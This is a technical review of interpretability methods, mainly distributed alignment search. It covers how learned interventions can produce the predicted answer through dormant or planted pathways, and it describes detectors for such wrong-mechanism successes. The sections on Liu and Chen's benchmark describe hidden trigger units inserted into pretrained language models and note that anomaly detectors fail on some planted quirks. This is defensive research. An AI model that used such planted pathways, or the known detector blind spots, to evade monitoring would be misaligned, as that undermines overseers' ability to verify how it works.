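Grant and colleagues accept that any divergence outside the null space could be pernicious, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete account of a network's mechanisms. They are more optimistic about practical projects and think many of them can rely on a large enough set of intervention tests. If an engineer only needs a steered model to behave well, testing it on many inputs checks this directly, whichever pathway produces the behavior.

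Such tests can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but they can't show that it is zero. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. This bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. In the toy network built by Grant and colleagues, a test set in which $c$ never exceeded 0.7 would show no failures for the patch on B1, however many examples it contained. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and check whether an intervention's effect varies with context.

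## Why learned interventions exceed the network's own effect

In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, the patch activated a hidden pathway by accident, since nobody had chosen the mean-difference vector for its effect on the output. Other methods choose directions for that effect. They train on many pairs of prompts to find a direction that makes the model answer as a hypothesis predicts, whether or not the network normally uses that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the most closely studied of these methods. Patching only the directions it learns often changes the output more than patching the whole state, even though the whole state contains those directions.

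### How distributed alignment search works

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For the IOI task, this variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. DAS then searches a state for the directions that hold the variable, rather than for individual neurons, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons.

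Each intervention uses a base prompt and a source prompt:

1. Run both prompts and save their states at the chosen site, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Rotate both states, so that their coordinates no longer correspond to single neurons.
3. Overwrite $k$ of the base state's rotated coordinates with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and continue the base run from it.

If the columns of $P$ are the $k$ chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the patched state is

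$$\hat{h} = h_b + P P^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

For each pair of prompts, the algorithm gives the answer $y^*$ that would follow if its variable had the value it takes on the source prompt. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $P$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y^* \mid \hat{h})$, summed over the pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. The researcher picks $k$ in the original method, while the Boundless version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

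Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Taking the first input from the source should make the output "true". Swapping the first neuron gives −0.26, which is "false", but swapping the first rotated coordinate gives 0.08, which is "true". In a larger network trained to determine whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that first checks whether the items in each pair are equal.

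A hypothesis with little content can also score perfectly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where the network still held the three numbers separately. Swapping everything that determines the answer always produces the source input's answer, whatever the network has computed by that point.

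### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that DAS can find a direction that controls a variable without being where the network stores it. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

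The unit $h_1$ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries the number from the input to the output. The table shows two ways of patching from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$.

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
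| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch adds half of that difference, 2, to $h_2$. The output doubles this change, so it rises by 4, as it would if the patch had replaced $x$.

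Measuring distance from natural states would not reveal the problem. The natural states form a line through (1, 0, 1), and both patches leave it, but the misleading patch ends closer to the line (2.45) than the patch along $h_3$ does (2.83). Both patches break the natural match between $h_1$ and $h_3$, which is harmless in itself because the output does not depend on $h_1$. The misleading patch also gives $h_2$ a value it never naturally takes.

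Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained a single DAS direction to carry the order of the two names in the neuron activations of an MLP layer that had contributed little to the task in an earlier analysis. For comparison, they trained a second direction in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit gap between the right and wrong names, where 100% closes the gap and more than 100% reverses it.

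| What they patched | Fall in logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right name, but patching one learned direction within it removed 46.7% of the gap. The matrix applied to these activations maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. The part of the learned direction in this null space cannot affect the output by itself, yet removing it reduced the effect to 13.5%. That part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the rest of the direction did. Both results are consistent with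 the learned direction combining a disconnected direction and a mostly dormant one.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used different names and sentence templates from the training prompts. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, and its effect was even stronger. They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

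The residual-stream direction did much better on this test. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the null space of the three name-copying heads' query matrices, which determine where those heads attend. Removing the part of the direction that lies in this null space barely weakened the patch. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' attention. They conclude that DAS can find directions the model uses, and recommend applying it to the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

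Makelov and colleagues' account may also explain the earlier finding that changing a layer's weights can overwrite a fact even if the layer does not seem to store it. They approximated such edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction. The approximation worked well in layers 20 to 35, but had almost no effect without its null-space part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway, and its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

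### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, regard the effects as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix. A direction that tracks a variable will therefore usually have a null-space part, and a test that penalizes directions for having one may reject good explanations.

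They apply the test to $h_3$, the unit that carries the number in the three-unit network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling the remainder to length 1, as in the original code, to increase the loss, but rescaling restores the full output of 5. It also does so for the misleading direction, whose remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the 20% that $h_3$ keeps. The test fails to separate the two directions either way, which supports the broader criticism. But the failure may be specific to this network, which has a single output and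 therefore only one direction at right angles to the null space. GPT-2's MLP has 768 such dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 direction shows anything worth explaining. It flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on Alpaca, DAS reached about 85%. They add that the logit gap can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same.

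Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components usually contribute to the same answer, and three components of this strength would change that answer. The normal gap was also about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, so closing nearly half of it is a much larger change than the one in Wu and colleagues' example.

There is a stronger objection to the other experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall by training separate DAS directions, each on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the source's answer, which many directions could do, and that nobody tested whether it works on other facts. They want DAS directions to be trained on many examples and to work on unseen ones.

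Wu and colleagues ran DAS on IOI themselves and agreed about where the information lies. Intervening on a single direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream after the same layer, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block and 4% in the MLP activations. No single attention head in the layer was enough, and the two most important heads together flipped less than 20% of answers. Wu and colleagues present this as a strength of DAS, which can find a variable spread over many heads.

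The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues admit that the true explanation has no settled definition. In their three-unit network, rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the misleading direction play the role of $h_3$. The MLP in GPT-2 could also contain two parts that both carry the name order and normally cancel. Patching one of them would then reveal real structure. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this happens in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

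The random-weights result supports their view, since training put no mechanism in random matrices. But it is not evidence against the narrower claim that the direction can control the output. The models in which Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways allow a more direct test, because the true mechanism is known.

### When a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure how much of a learned intervention's effect the network produces itself. Their reference is whole-state patching at the same site. It transfers everything the source run computed there and involves no training, so it cannot favour directions with a large effect.

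They begin with a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the state. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Patching the whole state changes the output by $w^\top \Delta$. Patching along one direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

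If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are at right angles to one another and span the whole state, their effects add up to the whole:

$$\sum_i e(d_i) = w^\top \Delta$$

A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back.

For example, let $w = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta = (1, 3)$. The output reads only the first coordinate, so patching the whole state changes it by 1. The largest effect of any single direction is

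$$e_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{10}\big) \approx 2.08$$

The best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, at about (0.81, 0.58). Patching along it moves the state by (2.08, 1.50) and has an effect of 2.08. The perpendicular direction accounts for the rest of $\Delta$, (−1.08, 1.50), and has an effect of −1.08, so the two effects add up to 1.

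The source run raises the first coordinate by only 1, but the learned patch raises it by 2.08. The output does not depend on the second coordinate, but the patch uses the large difference there to move the first coordinate further. The larger effect does not mean that the learned direction represents the variable more cleanly. The output depends only on the direction (1, 0), and patching along that direction has an effect of 1.

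The possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the whole state has a positive effect, the best single direction has

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times that effect. At 0° this ratio is 1, and at 80° it is about 3.4. At 90° the whole state has no effect, but some directions still do. Makelov and colleagues' combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction has this form.

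However, comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state shows only how much of an effect the network produces, and not whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would not expose it. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful, yet its effect is larger than that of the whole state, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

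### The effect of the training objective

Cross-entropy falls as the probability of the target answer rises, so training favours directions with a larger effect until that probability is close to 1. To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same kind of direction with different objectives. They used 14 models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and tasks that included subject-verb agreement, sentiment and factual recall.

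The first experiment patched the last state before the output. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt (the total effect). DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When training started from the same initial directions but penalised the squared distance from the total effect, the median difference from the total effect was only 3.0%.

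For tasks with two possible answers, the angle $\theta$ predicted the largest possible effect before any training, with a median error of 2.1–5.6% depending on the model. The median angle was 79.7°, so most of the change between the two states was in directions that barely affect the output.

Interventions trained with cross-entropy sometimes did not exceed the total effect even though they could have. Nearly all of these cases came from one kind of task, in which the models had to choose between "ever" and another word. The models already gave "ever" a probability of 0.003–0.006, so lowering its logit further would have increased the measured effect but hardly improved the cross-entropy loss. This is what one would expect if the objective causes the excess.

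Another possible explanation is that whole-state patching understates the effect of the feature under study because a second feature in the state counteracts it. Some agreement tasks change both the noun and its number, for example, from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs in which only the number changed, and DAS exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

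### Effects where whole-state patching shows none

Earlier in the network, a site usually carries only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 18,221 sites across six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either at the site alone or at the site together with one other part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these sites was 4% of the total effect, but about one in ten was above 43%.

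Much of the excess depends on attention. Patching a site can change both how strongly later positions attend to it and what they read from it. To separate the two, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention patterns at their values from the base run. Across all sites, this removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. Freezing also removed 75% of the effect of DAS at sites where whole-state patching had shown no effect. A learned direction can make later heads attend to a site that would otherwise receive little attention.

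Training with squared error did not solve the problem at these earlier sites when the target was the total effect, because the sites naturally produce less than that. The learned interventions exceeded the effect of whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% under cross-entropy. Changing the target to the effect of whole-state patching at each site removed most of the excess. This identifies the target as the cause, but an effect of the right size does not prove that a direction represents the right variable.

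### Published rankings and a reporting check

CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features, ranks DAS above its competitors by the size of their effects and reports whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the median ratio of the DAS score to this baseline was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They also found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded the baseline in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. With the error fixed, DAS still exceeded the baseline on all 19 affected tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

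In maps rebuilt for six models, DAS's entire lead over the baseline came from the amount by which its effect exceeded that of whole-state patching at the same sites. The ranking therefore favors the objective that maximizes the effect, and the lead is not evidence that DAS locates features better. By CausalGym's own selectivity measure, which subtracts a method's score on a task with arbitrary labels, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

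The re-analysis did not overturn every published reading. For one task, the route that CausalGym traced through a Pythia model matched the sites where whole-state patching had its largest effects. On a measure where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%, a published sentiment direction scored 109.8%, and 114.7% when Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran it. The uncertainty ranged from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not exceed that of whole-state patching.

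They propose a check in three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

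In each case, they also recommend repeating the measurement with attention frozen. The table shows the results of this check for Qwen2.5-0.5B reading the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects given as multiples of the total effect.

| Site | Whole state | DAS | Ratio | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
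| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | – | 0.006 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" at layer 10 seem to matter more than "sweet" at layer 8, but whole-state patching gives the opposite order. Freezing attention removes nearly all of the DAS effect at "cherished" but doesn't change the effect at the last state, because no attention follows it.

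Accuracy scores may not show the excess at all. In 317 of the cases where DAS exceeded the total effect, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right.

Whole-state patching is a useful reference, but it can mislead. If two parts of a state normally cancel, it measures only their net effect, although the network may use both. It can also overstate an effect because it mixes states from two runs. In Pythia-410M, patching the states at two words of a sentence had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt. The maps cover only patches at the last token of each part of the sentence, so they could miss an effect that the network carries through earlier tokens.

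### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS is a linear method because it can only rotate a state. A network might store a variable non-linearly, for example as an angle around a circle, and a more flexible map could in principle find it. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, some map will fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task, so a fit is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

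The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Some state in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Under these conditions, each state comes from only one input. A sufficiently complex map can therefore compute the algorithm's output after a swap and produce a state that leads the network to that output. The network then passes the test because of computation done by the map.

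Sutter and colleagues trained such maps by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, and used them to test a simple IOI algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely.

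This is a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggested to Sutter and colleagues that these maps may learn part of the task too. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show that even intervening along a single direction can have a larger effect than the network itself produces.

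Testing on new prompts can reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but not that it produces an excess that is the same for every prompt. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low, so it had learned something specific to the training names. But DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect on unseen IOI templates in all 13 cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested with two names.

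## How to detect a right answer reached by the wrong mechanism

Comparing a learned patch with whole-state patching measures the size of the patch's effect, but not its route through the network. A different kind of test is needed to find wrong-mechanism successes, in which an intervention produces the predicted answer through a computation that natural runs do not use.

Such a test is hard to develop because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a language model succeed for the right reason, so there is no ground truth to score a detector against. The most obvious signal, distance from natural states, rises for both harmless and harmful changes. In the toy network of Grant and colleagues, the patched states B1 + δ and B2 + δ are both 0.87 from the nearest natural state, but the answer comes from the hidden unit only for B1 + δ.

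Liu and Chen found the same problem in a larger synthetic network. When they set each distance measure's threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases, the measure also flagged 93–100% of harmless changes in the null space.

### Planting pathways in pretrained models

Liu and Chen created the missing ground truth by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124M parameters), Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They can switch these pathways off and repeat an intervention to see whether its success depended on them.

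The experiments used two tasks with paired prompts. In the subject-verb agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The prompts in a pair differ in one variable, and an intervention succeeds if the model gives the other prompt's answer. The decision margin, LD, is the difference between the two answers' logits.

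Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde{x}$ of a later MLP at the last token and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction and $b$ is slightly above the largest value that $u^\top \tilde{x}$ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. If the largest natural value is 4 and $b$ is 4.5, a patch that raises the value to 5.5 gives the unit an activation of 1. For most pathways, Liu and Chen scaled the output so that overshooting by one natural standard deviation moves the margin by about 3 logits.

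Each modified model has 24 such units. Half of them read directions in which natural states vary widely, so an intervention can trigger them by pushing the state too far along one of these directions. The others read directions in which natural states hardly vary, like the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' example. The pathways fall into four families, based on where the units send their output.

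| Family | Where the output goes | What is unusual when the pathway is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to token scores | New units, always zero on benchmark prompts, become active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron can leave its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of these neurons can leave their ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each limited to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

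Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible in individual units, so a test that checks one unit at a time can in principle find them. In-range pathways are harder to find.

The experiments ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, site, pathway family and random seed. The interventions included whole-state patches, mean-difference vectors at up to five times their normal size, and several kinds of DAS.

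Liu and Chen count an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. For example, an intervention counts if the margin in favour of the intended answer is 2 with the pathways on and −1 with them off. It would not count if the margin with them off were 0.8, because the intervention would still give the intended answer. A looser label, "pathway-dominated", covers both cases, since the pathways account for more than half of the margin in each.

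### Detectors that examine the patched state

Several existing detectors look mainly at the patched state itself:

- **Nearest neighbour** measures the distance to the closest natural state. It makes no assumption about the shape of the natural distribution, as *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) notes.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a state is from the natural average, relative to the natural spread in each direction. A shift of 1 counts as 0.1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but as 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.
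- **Local PCA** fits a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural states and measures the distance from that surface.
- **Algorithm 1** is the test by Grant and colleagues that adds a patched state's divergence to other natural states. Liu and Chen used 32 natural prompts and scored each intervention by the largest change in the margin.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance detects unusual inputs very well when they differ greatly from the training data but often fails when they are similar to it. States that produce a right answer by the wrong mechanism may well be similar to natural ones, so the method could miss them too. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching one learned direction never changes a state by more than the full difference between the two natural states, so it can activate a hidden pathway with a change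 of ordinary size.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), the detector that Liu and Chen propose, measures how much of the decision depends on unusual activity after the intervention. It has three steps:

1. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron over natural runs that end in that answer, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
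2. Run the intervention and record the model's answer and the margin, LD.
3. Repeat the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range for that answer, and record the new margin, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}}$.

The score is the margin lost to clamping, as a fraction of a typical natural margin:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}\,|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{natural}}|}$$

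Suppose the typical margin is 4 logits. After patching, the model's logit for "she" is 3 higher than its logit for "he", but clamping its later neurons puts "he" ahead by 1. The margin has fallen by 4 logits, equal to the typical margin, so the intervention's HPC is 1.

HPC also separates the two patched states in Grant and colleagues' toy network that nearest-neighbour distance does not distinguish. The class score can serve as the margin. The natural scores are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with a median of 0.125. B1 + δ scores 0.5, all from $u_3$, which is zero in every natural run. Clamping $u_3$ to zero removes the whole score, so HPC is 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. B2 + δ gets its score from $u_1$, at a value that $u_1$ also takes in a natural class A state, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is 0.

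A null-space change does not affect later activity, so it also scores zero. The method needs natural prompts and access to the model's activations, but no examples of harmful interventions.

Liu and Chen tested several versions of the clamp. The strict version clamps only neurons active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer, while the range version clamps every later neuron. Two projection versions first move each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to natural activations, then clamp, which could in principle catch an unnatural combination of ordinary values. For comparison, Liu and Chen also measured how far later activations were from natural ones, without testing whether the decision depended on the difference.

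### How well the detectors worked

The table gives each detector's AUROC among successful interventions. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average across the four models and two tasks.

| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
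|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance of later activations | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC, strict | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC, range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored below chance for every model and pathway family, at 0.21–0.46. Wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change.

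Reversing the rule to flag states close to natural ones would not give a reliable detector. On agreement in the two Pythia models, these distances scored near chance, at 0.47–0.62. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for pathway-dominated ones, local PCA scored 0.53–0.84, so greater distance again indicated the wrong mechanism.

This is a problem for software that already classifies interventions by distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its patching tool flags states with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if the intervention's effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. Since every successful intervention has an effect large enough to change the answer, the label for a success depends mostly on Mahalanobis distance, which ranged from 0.28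 to 0.82 in Liu and Chen's benchmark. The tool would not flag a success reached by the wrong mechanism if its states stayed close to natural ones, and it could label a genuine success pernicious if its states were far from natural ones. The benchmark did not include reward models, so how often either error occurs in them is unknown.

Measuring later activations worked better than measuring the patched state, and testing whether the decision depended on those activations usually worked better still. On visible pathways, the range version of HPC scored at least 0.82 for every model and task. The strict version did well on silent pathways but scored only 0.51–0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, which use neurons that are also active in natural runs.

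Some of this success follows from the design. Liu and Chen label the cases by switching the pathway off, and for a silent pathway this is almost the same as clamping the new units to their natural value of zero. They describe the visible families as sanity checks and as an upper bound on how well the method can do.

The averages also give every configuration equal weight, even those with only a few wrong-mechanism successes. On GPT-2's gender task, the range version averaged 0.83–0.87 for visible pathways, but 0.68–0.77 when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions. Individual configurations were also unstable. When they repeated one on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

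The range version failed on in-range pathways in most settings, scoring 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models, with its lowest result on Qwen's gender task. The local projection version recovered much of the loss on the Pythia models (0.73–0.85) and on Qwen's agreement task (0.85), but it stayed near chance on the gender task for GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48). No detector was reliably better than chance on in-range pathways in Qwen's gender task, although only six of its 24 configurations had enough cases to score.

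Mechanistic anomaly detection, a related field, has run into the same difficulty. It uses a model's internal activity to flag inputs on which the model may be working differently from usual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models with planted quirks. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

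### How often DAS used the planted pathways

The benchmark also shows which route DAS uses when more than one is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, then measured how many of its successes were pathway-dominated. They also tested a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions in which natural states vary most or the direction DAS had learned on the unmodified model. If those directions hold the genuine signal, restricted DAS should fail unless it finds another route. The table gives results for visible pathways.

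| Model | DAS, gender: through pathways | DAS, agreement: through pathways | Restricted DAS, gender: success rate | Restricted DAS, gender: through pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

On the gender task, 81–100% of ordinary DAS's successes went mainly through the planted silent pathways, which use units that no benchmark prompt activates. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect this, because DAS gave the intended answer on 91% of GPT-2's gender examples with these pathways present.

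However, DAS does not always rely on hidden pathways. It barely used them for agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. It also used in-range pathways much less, for 6–25% of its gender successes. These results are consistent with gradient descent taking whichever route lowers the loss most easily. A training penalty on unnatural later activity made DAS return to the natural route in GPT-2.

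The pathways could also distort results without influencing training. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned on the unmodified models and applied them, at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength, to models with visible pathways. Between 31% and 77% of the gender successes were pathway-dominated. In these cases the direction may well have been sound, and pushing the activations too far along it was enough to trigger a planted unit.

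Restricted DAS results are harder to interpret on the agreement task. In the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16–24% of examples with visible pathways, but only 20–51% of those successes were pathway-dominated. The agreement signal probably extends beyond the 32 excluded directions, so success after excluding them does not by itself show that the mechanism is wrong.

### What the test finds in unmodified models

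Planted pathways can test what a detector finds, but not how often comparable pathways exist in ordinary models. To look for such pathways, Liu and Chen applied HPC to successful interventions on the same four models without planted units. They counted cases with a score above 1, which means clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. They added the IOI task for three of the models.

For whole-state patching, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes exceeded this threshold in any model and task. Qwen's gender task is weak evidence because interventions there rarely changed the answer.

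Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples when Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction learned by ordinary DAS. None of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 agreement successes (about 32%) and 10 of 71 gender successes exceeded it. When they excluded the top four directions of variation instead of one, 47 of 155 agreement successes (about 30%) exceeded it.

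All the flagged cases in Qwen came from patches at the last token in layer 20. They involved neurons that are active in natural runs but that the patch pushed outside their natural ranges, as in the hijack and distributed families. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, they cannot confirm that the model does not normally use this route.

A score above 1 also calls for caution because the answer may survive without the out-of-range activity, even though that activity supplies a lot of margin. For example, if the typical margin is 4 and clamping lowers the patched margin from 12 to 6, HPC is 1.5 but the answer stays the same. The flagged interventions in Qwen did have larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site.

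An exploratory test on Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests that this happens often. With hijack pathways present, 283 of 447 successes scored above 1, but only 116 of the 447 needed the pathways to produce their answer. At least 167 of the 283 flagged interventions, or 59%, would have given the same answer with the pathways off. Without planted pathways, none of 591 successes in this model scored above 1, so the false alarms may arise mostly when there is unusual activity to detect.

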